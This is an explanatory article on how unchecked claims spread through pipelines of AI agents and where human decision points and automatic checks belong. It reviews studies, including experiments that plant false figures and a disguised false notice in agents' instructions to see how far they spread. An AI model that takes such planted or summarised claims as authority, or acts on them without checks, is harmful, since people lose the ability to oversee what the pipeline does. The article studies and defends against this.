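# Human decision points in pipelines of AI agents: keeping generated summaries from becoming authority

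## How a generated summary becomes a source

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a company's ordering system and reading the results, until it finishes. Organisations often arrange several agents in a pipeline, where one agent's output becomes another's input. For example, one agent may read incoming mail, a second place orders and a third write the weekly report. The text or data that one agent passes to the next is called a handoff, and it is often a summary. Many pipelines also have a memory store, a database where agents save statements that they or other agents later retrieve.

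In a pipeline of AI agents, a model often reads what another model has written. An unchecked claim can therefore pass from summary to memory to report until agents, and the people who supervise them, treat it as established or approved. Proposed remedies include automatic checks, labels, and points at which work stops until a person decides. All of them take it as given that agents compress much of what they pass on.

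### Why handoffs are short, and what they leave out

A model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, a limit called the context window. When an agent's accumulated material outgrows the window, the software around it runs a context compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the material. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), whatever the compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session. There are also reasons to summarize before the window is full, since models recall details less accurately as it fills and the operator pays to process all the material at every turn. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, rely on model-written summaries, as do the widely used frameworks LangChain and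 LlamaIndex. Agents also condense material when they hand it to one another. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on that company's engineering guide, describes subordinate agents that use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000.

In a demonstration in *Context engineering* (2026), Anthropic's Isabella He had an agent read eight synthetic review documents on ageing research, about 329,000 tokens in all. A compaction then replaced them with a summary of about 2,783 tokens. The summary kept three headline facts, such as which vertebrate has the shortest life, but lost three values from appendix tables, including a heterogeneity statistic, which measures how far the underlying studies disagree. She picked the six details to illustrate this loss, and her test only searched the summary for strings such as "18" and "60", so the result is weak evidence of how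 often compaction loses details in general. The run's log shows more clearly how the agent came to use the summary as its source, because after the compaction it made two keyword searches and wrote its final comparison without reopening any of the eight documents.

*KVMem* (2026) states the problem formally. Let *H* be the history of a session and *C(H)* its compacted form. Because compaction loses information, some different histories *H₁* and *H₂* have the same compacted form, *C(H₁) = C(H₂)*. The summary cannot answer a later question that depends on the difference between them, and the model wrote the summary before it knew the question. Suppose that an outside auditor reported a finding in *H₁*, while a salesman claimed it in *H₂*. If both are compacted to the same sentence, no human or model reading that sentence can tell which happened.

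The details that go first are often the ones that seemed irrelevant to the next step: the source, the date, the doubt, and who said it. Two terms cover most of this loss. Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what it was derived from; verification status is whether anyone has checked it, who or what did so, and with what result. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues that prose summaries erase provenance, and adds that a reader cannot detect the errors from the compacted text alone. Summaries also gain material. Compaction prompts ask for decisions and next steps, so the result mixes facts from the agent's environment with the summarising model's own reasoning, as Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, observed. In one widely used compressor they traced 83% of failed runs to an action that carried out a particular summary entry, and no output from the environment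 supported most of those entries. (Successful runs presumably follow their summaries too, so the figure does not tell us how often a summary causes a failure.)

Summarizing can also change who appears to be speaking. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the software inserted the model's summary as a user message, where the agent otherwise finds the words of the person it works for. Memory stores have a related defect, which *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls authority collapse, in which an entry keeps a claim but drops the source's limits on how the claim may be used.

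Agents can still perform tasks well when they work from summaries. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared compaction methods on long, realistic tasks and found none that consistently beat an agent's default summary of its own work, even when the software also saved the full text to disk. For two models with million-token windows, starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no meaningful difference. Harsher methods lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points on PaperBench, a test in which agents replicate research papers. But these scores measure how well agents perform the task. An agent can place an order correctly while relying on a record that lists an unchecked supplier as approved, and a score for the order would not reflect that problem.

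### An invented example

The following case is an invention. A company buys from a new supplier and uses a pipeline of agents to handle the paperwork.

| Step | What happens | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier writes: "our security review is complete" | An interested party makes a claim |
| 2 | An intake agent summarises: "security review complete" | "Our" disappears, and with it the speaker |
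| 3 | The memory store keeps: "supplier approved on security" | A finished review turns into an approval |
| 4 | A purchasing agent places an order and cites the memory | An action now rests on the entry |
| 5 | A weekly report cites the purchase | A further document seems to support the entry |
| 6 | The next agent retrieves the report as evidence | The pipeline's output returns to it as a source |
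| 7 | A manager approves a payment on the strength of the report | A person's authority attaches to the chain |

Most of these steps look harmless, and the supplier's sentence may be true. Step 3 does the most damage. A review can be complete and still list ten open vulnerabilities, so "complete" doesn't mean "passed". Approval is also the buyer's decision, and nobody at the buying company had made it.

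The pipeline fails in two separate ways. First, it accepts a false or unchecked claim as true. The supplier may not have finished its review, or may have finished it with a bad result, and nobody checked. Second, it treats an assertion as permission. No one with authority over security at the buying company approved this supplier, and even a real review with an excellent result would not change that. Conversely, a security officer might read a forged review and sign a genuine approval based on false information.

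To settle the fact, somebody has to read the review or ask whoever carried it out, whereas settling the permission means finding the person entitled to give it and asking them. A perfect fact-checker behind the intake agent might well have confirmed that the review was complete, but it would not have corrected the word "approved" one step later. It therefore helps to separate drafts from decisions. A decision is content that a person or body with the authority to do so has adopted, and agents may act on it. A draft is generated content that may inform work but authorises nothing, such as the memory entry in step 3, even though that entry is worded as a decision.

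### The closed loop

Step 6 makes the pipeline a closed loop, in which the system's outputs return to it as sources without being checked against anything outside it. An agent that now looks up the supplier's security status finds a memory entry, an order and a report. These agree, but all three derive from one sentence in a letter. Because they are not independent sources, their agreement does not confirm what the letter said.

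Reusing earlier output is harmless in itself, and a pipeline would be of little use without it. If a security engineer had opened the supplier's review, noted its scope and result, and saved an entry under her own name, agents could cite that entry a hundred times, and anyone who followed the citations back would still reach something outside the pipeline that a person had examined. Similarly, a coding agent can build on its own earlier code after running it against a test suite, provided that it did not also write the tests. In the supplier's case, the citations lead from the report to the order, then to the memory, and finally to the supplier's own claim, which would still be the only source if agents added more citations.

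People created such loops long before agents did. In circular reporting, a claim appears to have several independent sources when all of them go back to one. For example, the Casio F-91W digital watch came out in 1989, but in 2009 somebody entered 1991 as its release year on Wikipedia, and in 2011 a BBC article repeated the error. Primary sources confirmed 1989 more than once, but the BBC article made the wrong year hard to remove because Wikipedia's editors normally consider the BBC reliable. The correct year returned only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, described the error in a 2019 story that editors could cite.

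### Human decision points

A human decision point is a place in the pipeline where work stops until a named person accepts, changes or rejects something. It is one kind of gate, which is an automatic or human check that a claim or action must pass before it moves on. Step 7, where the manager approves a payment, is a human decision point. Her approval doesn't establish anything about the supplier's security, but an agent that later finds a paid invoice with her name on it may well treat it as further proof that the supplier is cleared.

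People cannot approve every action in a long chain, so designers choose which ones need approval based on risk, how hard the action is to undo, and how sensitive the things it affects are. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singaporean regulator, lists four triggers for approval in its governance framework for agents: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and user-defined boundaries. The rest of the chain gets looser oversight, such as monitoring the agent while it runs or reviewing its actions in batches.

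The major platforms have separately developed much the same mechanism. The agent pauses before a consequential action, the software shows a person structured information about it, and the agent resumes only after that person makes an explicit decision, which the software records. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. LangChain lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject individual tool calls under a policy the developer sets.

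Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers two levels of human confirmation in its Bedrock Agents service. *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* explains them with the example of an employee who asks an assistant for three days off. Under user confirmation, the software shows the employee the function the agent plans to call and the values it will use. If the employee approves, the agent makes the call. Under return of control, the agent prepares the request and passes it to the application, which displays it as a form. The employee may notice that the leave begins on a Sunday, change the date and submit the form, and the application then carries out the request. The application also has to validate the employee's changes, because the agent checks the request against the leave balance before handing it over. If the balance is five days and the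 employee changes three days to 100, only the application's validation can catch the error.

AWS closed Bedrock Agents to new customers on 30 July 2026 but continues it for existing ones under the name Agents Classic. In its successor, AgentCore, developers reproduce return of control with inline function tools, according to AWS's guide *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. The agent calls the tool, then pauses until the customer's own code answers. The guide's feature-by-feature comparison of the two services has no separate entry for user confirmation, so a developer who wants a yes-or-no prompt would presumably build it with an inline function tool too.

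According to AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, both tiers suit cases where the person using the application also approves the action. That covers an employee booking their own leave, but not a supplier payment approved by a manager who never deals with the purchasing agent. For separate reviewers, AWS recommends a workflow that issues a token and pauses. An approval application shows the reviewer the case and returns the token with the decision. If nobody answers in time, the workflow normally blocks the action. AWS also warns against sending every action to a reviewer, because people who must approve everything begin to rubber-stamp. It also warns against showing reviewers a proposed action without the reasoning and data behind it.

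In the supplier's case, a confirmation prompt before the order would show the manager a function name, a supplier and an amount, and return of control would let her change the amount. Unless the developer adds it to the display, neither would show her the claim that the order relies on, "Supplier approved on security", so she could read every field carefully and never see the error. A checkpoint between two agents is more likely to catch it. AWS's *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems*, an account of a talk at the company's 2025 conference, favours placing the checkpoint at the boundary between agents and describes reviewers who correct a value so that the next step receives the corrected one. Here that boundary lies between the intake agent and the memory store, where a person could compare the proposed entry with the supplier's letter and strike out "approved"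 before any agent had acted on it.

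## False facts in a chain of agents, and where to check them

An unchecked claim is easiest to study in a one-way chain, where each agent reads only what the previous agent wrote. A researcher can plant a false figure at one end and look for it at the other. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, did this with company accounts. In its opening example, the first agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold, the amount the company spent on making what it sold, as $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion. Researchers call a plausible but false output of this kind a hallucination.

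Four agents handle the number in turn. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings and passes on a wrong one. An Analyst, which sees only the Researcher's text, calculates that costs rose 8.3% over the year. A Writer turns this into a sentence about cost headwinds and supply chain disruptions. A Reviewer, which has no filings to compare the report with, checks only that it is consistent with itself and approves it.

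The error takes more work to find at each step. Anyone with the filing can quickly check "$71.2 billion" against it. To check "8.3%", they also need the previous year's figure and have to redo the division. The remark about supply chains contains no number to look up, and it gives a reason for a cost that Boeing never had.

### How detection changes along the chain

Singh and Pawar built this chain with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in all four roles. They took 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about real company filings with answers by experts. A program then altered two or three figures per question in the Researcher's output, 346 in all. It moved amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. (The Boeing figure is off by only 12.8%, so it is apparently an illustration and not one of the 346.)

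Two checkers then examined each agent's output. The first was GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, which judged the output without any sources. The second was a program that compared the numbers with FinanceBench's answers and evidence, and with the Researcher's text before it was altered.

| Output checked | GPT-4o judge, no sources | Reference checker | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
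| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The judge's detection rate fell by 21.1 points, and more than half of that drop came when the Analyst turned raw figures into ratios. The Reviewer, which mostly edits, made little difference. Both checkers missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final reports. Singh and Pawar state that every error was detectable in the Researcher's output, but their table gives 97.7%. Their records support only the weaker claim that at least one checker caught each error at one or more of the four stages.

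Some of the errors counted as undetected had probably dropped out of the text, so a lower detection rate does not necessarily mean that the errors were better hidden. The Writer condenses the analysis into 300 to 500 words and leaves out some figures. In a later run without any checks, the false figure was present in 96.8% of cases after the Researcher but in only 65.9% after the Writer. That run used a different model, so the two series are not strictly comparable.

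Singh and Pawar next tested whether more capable models catch more errors. They put each model in the easiest position, reading the Researcher's raw figures, again without sources. Meta's Llama-3-70B caught 51.4% of the errors, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. Three of the four models caught at least 95% of the altered percentages. They caught only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, because a cost figure that is 15% too high looks much like any other cost figure.

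The paper calls this a structural ceiling and projects that the best of these models would catch only 60–65% at the end of the chain, although that model was not tested there. Results from five models (counting GPT-4o) cannot establish a ceiling, and stronger models now exist. A large model may also have learned what Boeing spent during training, since the filings are public. But the reasoning behind the claim holds for facts a model has no access to, such as the terms of a private contract or the result of a new supplier's security review. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for the judge or the sceptics, and a model that flagged every figure would have scored 100%.

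### A check at the end, or at every handoff

In the third experiment, Singh and Pawar compared places to check by running three versions of the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks, the second had a single check after the Reviewer, and the third had a gate at each of the three handoffs. At each gate, a program compared the figures with reference values, marked those that were off by more than 2%, and added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected figure.

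| Result | No check | Check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survive in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors replaced by the correct value | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates made a large difference, but this comparison cannot support Singh and Pawar's conclusion that when one verifies matters more than whether one verifies. The end check could detect errors but not correct them, because no agent came after it and nothing held the report back. The survival rate with this check therefore had to stay near the baseline however many errors it found, and the difference of 2.3 points is variation between runs. A company whose end check found errors would presumably stop the report or send it back. To compare timing alone, the experiment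 would have needed an end check with the same power to correct errors as the gates.

The gates also had the advantage of holding the reference answers, which a working pipeline seldom has. If it had them, it would have little need for an agent to extract the figures. It may well have the filing itself, but the gate would then have to find the right line, year and unit before comparing anything. The low rate of wrong interventions, one in 266, also depends on having the reference answers.

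Even so, catching an error did not always repair it. In 87 of the 266 cases that the gates caught (32.7%), the false value disappeared but the next agent failed to carry the correct one forward, so the number was missing from the report. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's input instead of relying on a note. They attribute most of the drop in quality to these omissions, and put the drop at 0.51 points by comparing the gates with the end check. But the end check changed nothing in the reports, and those reports still scored 0.28 points higher than the reports with no check, so differences of that size evidently arise by chance. Reports from the gated chain scored only 0.23 points lower than those from the unchecked chain, so the experiment doesn't establish that gates reduce quality. The evaluator also had no sources, so it could not give a report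 credit for being correct.

### Testing the model against its own tables

Singh and Pawar describe the chain as a Markov process, a model in which the next step depends only on the present state and not on the path that led to it. They take the share of errors that each gate missed as the probability that an error escapes at that point. This gives 24.6% after the Researcher, 48.3% after the Analyst and 89.3% after the Writer. The chance of surviving the whole chain is the product:

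*P(survival)* = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

The measured rate was 16.2%, and they attribute the difference to reformatted and rounded numbers that the gates failed to match. A more basic problem is that an error that gets past one gate nearly always gets past the others, presumably because all three run the same matching program and fail on the same formats. If the misses were independent, as the product assumes, the three gates together would have caught 89.4% of the errors. They caught 76.9%, and the gate after the Researcher alone caught 75.4%. That gate caught about 261 errors and missed about 85, and the two later gates found only about five of those 85. On the model's assumptions, the gate after the Analyst alone should have found 44 of them.

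The catch rates for the later gates also need a different denominator. All three rates are shares of the original 346 errors, but many false figures were already gone from the text before it reached the later gates. The table below gives the catches as a share of the false figures still present. The last column is calculated from the published rates, assuming that each gate caught only figures that were still there.

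| Output checked | False figure present, no checks | False figure present, with gates | Gate's catches, of all 346 | Catches, of figures still present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

On this reading, the gate after the Analyst worked about as well as the one before it. Nearly every error it caught was one that the earlier gate had already flagged and the Analyst had passed on anyway. (The Analyst may sometimes have quoted the refuted figure next to the correct one, which would inflate the count.) Repeating the check seems to have helped, because the share of false figures then fell from 70.2% to 24.6%, much more steeply than in the chain without checks. Singh and Pawar's advice that the first gate is worth more than the other two combined therefore looks doubtful. The first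 gate found almost all the errors that any gate found, but the next agent often ignored its corrections.

The gate after the Writer caught only 10.7% of errors, partly because two earlier gates had already removed most of what it could catch. In the first experiment, which had no gates, the reference checker still found 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's final text, so the low figure does not show that nearly 90% of errors become unrecoverable once they are in prose.

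The remaining result is more modest. With or without sources, a checker found 21 to 25 percentage points more of the errors in the raw figures than in the finished report. At any given stage, the checker with reference values found 12 to 20 points more than the judge without them. A late check with references (67.1%) did nearly as well as an early one without (72.0%). A late reading of polished prose by a model with no sources, as at the end of the Boeing example, did worst. Early checks against sources find more errors than late review of prose without them, and timing and sources contribute about equally to the difference.

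### Agents that correct, soften and delete

Agents do more than pass errors on. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked models' unprompted errors as later agents revised the text. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, none of them among the strongest now available. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less support. The score combines the claim's similarity to a list of reference facts with a judge model's verdict.

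In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims from one answer to the next and found that later agents corrected 35.2% of them, weakened the error in 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. In another 3.8% of cases, an agent damaged or removed a correct claim.

Hallucination scores improved along these chains, but accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. An agent can lower its hallucination score by cutting claims or making them vaguer, which removes true details along with false ones. A single agent that could retrieve documents had a hallucination score of 0.352, worse than the chain's, but its accuracy was higher, at 0.815. Access to documents helped accuracy, but two rounds of revision did not.

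The main runs also can't show whether the score fell because revision improved the text or because the last model makes fewer unsupported claims in any position. Judging by the published averages, GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The overall score for LLaMA-3-70B matches the score for the last agent in the three-agent chains to six decimal places. In a separate test of all six orders, chains ending with LLaMA-3-70B scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it answered first, so having earlier answers to work from seems to help, though probably by less than the fall in the main runs suggests.

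Errors are easier to correct in this setting than in Singh and Pawar's. Models are trained on a good deal of text about photosynthesis, so one can correct another's mistake without looking anything up. Every agent also had access to the original question, whereas the Analyst in the Boeing example had only the Researcher's text.

### Wrong answers that leave no trace

A corrupted input can also change the route a pipeline takes. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, used 32 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions, choosing ones that come with files such as spreadsheets, reports, images or recordings. A coordinating model decided which specialised agent should work next. The researchers ran each task with clean inputs and again after damaging what the agents had extracted from the file, for example by swapping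 two table columns or adding noise like that of a bad scan. They collected 614 pairs of runs with GPT-5-mini, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B.

To compare two runs, they reduced each to a sequence of events, such as which agent the coordinator chose and whether a tool call succeeded, and ignored the wording. They then counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divided by the length of the longer one. A value of 0 means both runs took the same steps, and 1 means they had nothing in common.

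In 40.3% of the pairs, the damaged run took a different route but reached the same answer. In 39.9%, both the route and the answer changed, and 4.5% showed no effect. The remaining 15.3% are the most troubling, because the pipeline went through nearly the same steps as before but gave a different answer. Mazhar and colleagues call this silent semantic corruption. In one such case, a watermark over an image made the agents leave out part of a list of fractions, though every agent and tool ran in the usual order.

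Recovery here means giving the same answer as the clean run, so a pipeline that gave the same wrong answer both times also counts. The researchers acknowledge that the exact shares depend on the models and on the arrangement of the agents. GPT-5-mini, for example, took a detour and recovered in 48.6% of its runs, compared with 35.4% for LLaMA-3.1-70B.

Common safeguards check for failed tools, repeated retries and exhausted budgets. They miss silent corruption, which triggers none of these and uses about as many tokens as a clean run. A run that takes a detour and recovers uses a median of 1.5 times as many tokens and may set off an alarm. In one case, stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells stretched the work from three steps to nine, but the answer came out the same. An operator who cut off runs with high token use would have stopped that one. However, only 16.3% of the runs that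 used more than twice the normal number of tokens gave correct answers. Finding silent corruption requires checking the content, for example that a table's headers still line up with its columns, or that no division's growth exceeds the whole company's revenue.

### Where to place automatic checks

Checking everything is expensive. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, a study from Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, measured several methods in which models check a model's output, by criticising it, debating it or comparing several attempts. A single check could take up to 28.9 times as long as producing the output, and cost up to 53.2 times as much. Some checks even lowered accuracy. (The numeric gates in Singh and Pawar's chain used no model and added about 0.9 seconds in total, so the price depends heavily on whether a program can do the checking.)

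Ro and colleagues tested where checks are worthwhile by planting faults at every position in more than 100 workflows for reasoning, mathematics and programming, and measuring how far the final accuracy fell. Faults in the last agent did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle agents did the least, because later agents often repaired them. The researchers therefore start by checking the last agent, then check the first, and use any remaining checks on middle agents that combine many inputs.

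This result is compatible with the advice to check early because the two studies planted their errors in different places. Singh and Pawar put every error into the first output, where an early gate has the best chance of finding it. Ro and colleagues also put faults into the last agent's output, which no earlier check could have caught, and their checkers could revise what they rejected. A chain that acts on its results needs a check on the facts that enter it and another on what leaves it. The final check needs access to the sources and the power to stop the output, which the end check in Singh and Pawar's experiment lacked.

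Ro and colleagues shortened runs by up to 48.7% by letting later agents start before a check had finished and rolling back their work if the check failed. This suits calculations and drafts, but nobody can roll back a completed payment, so a check on an irreversible action has to finish before the action starts.

Singh and Pawar also recommend checking wherever the outputs of parallel agents merge and before anything enters a memory store, though they tested neither. *Sherlock* supports the first check, since faults in its workflows did more damage in agents that combined many inputs. The case for the second is that a memory entry stays available to tasks nobody has planned yet, and every agent that retrieves it inherits its errors. *Sherlock* found that the number of agents reading an output made almost no difference to the damage, but its workflows ended with the task, so that finding may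 not apply to memory.

A gate also needs something to check claims against. Where no list of answers exists, a company can write rules instead, such as the largest discount a contract allows. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a product that uses such rules, made by Elina's company, SynWe. Elina tested it on six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the only model. The gates themselves use no language model. In one insurance case, they stopped a payout of €1,310 because the contract allowed only €810.

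Elina reviewed all 94 cases in which the gates stopped a workflow and found that 35 (37%) were false alarms on correct work. In hospital triage, 17 of 22 stops were false alarms. Most false alarms came from faults in the gates, such as settings left over from earlier trials or a rule that treated "no known allergies" as a missing answer. The first version of her paper counted many of these stops as successes because the scoring program gave full marks for almost any early halt, and she withdrew its claim of an improvement in every workflow. If false alarms count as failures, the gates made results worse in four of the six workflows. Singh and Pawar's gates made only one wrong intervention in 266, but the correct figures were already known. Elina's results are probably closer to what a company would see in its first weeks. Even well-written rules also let through false statements that don't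 break any of them. She recommends starting in a mode that records warnings without stopping anything.

Another option for numbers is to have ordinary code calculate them instead of a model. In *Think Fast, Talk Smart* (2026), a study of health reports, an average of 0.7% of the numbers in the text were wrong or unsupported across six models when code worked out the figures and a model only wrote the text around them. The share was 16.9% when a model made the numerical observations and comparisons instead. In the Boeing chain, code could have computed the annual change from the filing and attached both figures to the handoff, so that the Writer never had to take a percentage from another agent's prose. The code would still need the right input, because if it were given $71.2 billion, its arithmetic would be correct but the percentage would be wrong.

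## Agents that confirm one another, and the quarantine of unverified claims

In Singh and Pawar's chain, text moved in one direction, so no agent saw its own claim again. In many other pipelines, agents read one another's output over several rounds, either in a shared chat or through a coordinating agent that collects their work. A claim can then return to the agent that made it after two or three others have repeated it, and the repetition is easy to mistake for confirmation.

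Suppose an agent writes "the supplier passed its review" four times as often when the supplier has passed as when it has not. Starting from even odds, one such statement raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%. Three agents writing it independently raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability above 98%. But if the second and third agents only copied the first, the probability stays at 80%, because they would have written the same thing whether or not the supplier had passed. The statements look the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know where each one came from to tell which calculation applies, and summaries tend to omit that information.

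Agents can also agree without reading each other's answers. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conformity bias, where agents reinforce an error that one of them has voiced, from monoculture collapse, where agents built on the same or similar models share a blind spot. In one of its invented examples, five fraud-detection agents built on one base model all miss the same scheme, and the system reports high confidence because all five agree. Hiding the agents' answers from each other would prevent conformity bias but would not have helped here. The report describes these failures but does not measure how often they occur.

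### How a claim spreads through a network

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe conformity with a model that resembles those used for epidemics. It follows a single false claim. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it, and mentioning the claim in order to reject it does not count. The probability of adoption changes from one round to the next as follows:

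*sᵢ(t+1)* = (1 − δ) *sᵢ(t)* + (1 − *sᵢ(t)*) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *aᵢⱼ* *sⱼ(t)*)]

- *sᵢ(t)* is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*.
- δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a round, through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.
- *aᵢⱼ* is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output, and 0 otherwise.
- β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after meeting it in one other agent's output.

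The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. Each factor in the product is the chance that reading agent *j* leaves agent *i* unconvinced, so one minus the product is the chance that at least one agent convinces agent *i*. Xie and colleagues average *sᵢ(t)* over all agents to get the claim's coverage, and call it false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen level for a set number of rounds.

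While few agents hold the claim, the equation is nearly linear, and coverage is multiplied each round by about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*). *A* is the table of all the *aᵢⱼ*, and its spectral radius ρ(*A*), the size of its largest eigenvalue, measures how strongly the links feed back into one another. Coverage grows at first if βρ(*A*) is larger than δ.

Take three agents that all read one another, which gives ρ = 2. For networks of this type, the researchers' fit gave β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. The growth factor is then 1 − 0.025 + 0.74 = 1.715, so a claim that each agent holds with a probability of 1% rises to 1.7% after one round and 2.9% after two. To make it die out, agents would have to drop the claim more than 74% of the time in every round. If one agent is certain to hold the claim at the start, the full equation gives these values:

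| Round | First agent | Each of the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 37.0% | 57% |
| 2 | 95.7% | 64.3% | 75% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 80.8% | 86% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 89.3% | 91% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 93.1% | 94% |

In the second round, the second agent can pick up the claim from the first agent or the third. The third has it only because the first started it, but the equation counts them as separate sources, which raises the second agent's chance of adopting the claim from 36% to 45%. If the first agent were on its own, its probability of holding the claim would gradually fall to 88% by round five. With all three agents, that probability stops falling after round three and starts to rise, because the other two keep repeating the claim back to the first.

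The fitted values call for some caution. Xie and colleagues ran five agents for five rounds, 20 times per type of network, and tracked a meaningless random codeword. They counted an agent as having adopted the codeword if its output contained the exact string. β therefore measures how readily agents copy a codeword, which may differ from how readily they accept a false statement. They also fitted two parameters to only four data points per network, so a close fit was to be expected. When they fitted the model to logs with actual false claims, the mean squared error was 0.029, a typical miss of about 17 percentage points.

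### Where the growth condition fails

In a one-way chain, no output returns to the agent that wrote it, so all eigenvalues of *A* are zero and ρ(*A*) = 0. The condition for growth becomes 0 > δ, which is false however large β is. An error can still travel the whole length of such a chain. With β = 0.92, the value fitted to the chain, a claim has a 0.92⁴ ≈ 72% chance of reaching the fifth agent even if each agent reads its predecessor only once. In the codeword experiment, 92% of the agents in the chain ended up with the codeword.

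Xie and colleagues define this chain in an appendix but never discuss the fact that its spectral radius is zero. They use the growth condition to explain cascades in general, though two of the six frameworks they tested are chains, and their table of threshold values covers only a star and a mesh. They do call the related risk ratio, βρ(*A*)/δ, a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor. The condition shows whether repetition can amplify a claim but not how far the claim can travel, so a designer who finds ρ = 0 still needs the gates that Singh and Pawar tested.

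### One planted notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested six common software frameworks by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions and counting how many agents came to rely on it. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains; LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, in which a central agent directs the workers; and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes, in which every agent sees the whole conversation. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice. In LangChain, 89.2% did on average. These teams included reviewers, who did not stop the notice from spreading, although Reid and colleagues list the lack of a critic or verifier among the things that make conformity more likely.

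The test was hard because the notice appeared among the system-level instructions, which agents normally treat as coming from the operator. In a separate test, the researchers inserted false claims as ordinary messages. Plainly worded claims seldom reached the final result, with rates at or near zero in most settings and one exception of 46.7% for MetaGPT on mathematical problems. Claims disguised to look legitimate got through in 77% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the range was 32% to 52%. Agents evidently reject some false claims, but they are much less likely to reject one that appears to have backing.

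Xie and colleagues also corrected the error at different steps and counted the rounds of contaminated material that had accumulated by then. The count was 1.0 at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. They call this growing burden consensus inertia. However, the count is almost bound to rise the later the correction comes, and it doesn't show whether the agents accepted the correction. It is more useful as a measure of how much extra cleanup a late correction requires, because plans, code and test criteria may all rest on the false premise by then.

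### What a central agent does to errors

The position of the first error matters most when the agents are arranged in a star. When Xie and colleagues planted the notice with the central agent, it spread to 100% of the team in both LangGraph and CrewAI. When they planted it with a worker, it spread to 9.7% of the team in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. They conclude that the LangGraph supervisor stops information from passing between workers.

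That may be only part of the explanation. These teams had four agents, so a worker that always repeated the notice would account for 25%, assuming the figures are average shares of the team, as elsewhere in the paper. Both results are well below that, so many workers apparently never repeated the notice, perhaps because the supervisor had not called on them. In those runs the hub had nothing to filter. The result shows how much damage a mistaken hub can do, but it is weaker evidence that a hub catches other agents' mistakes.

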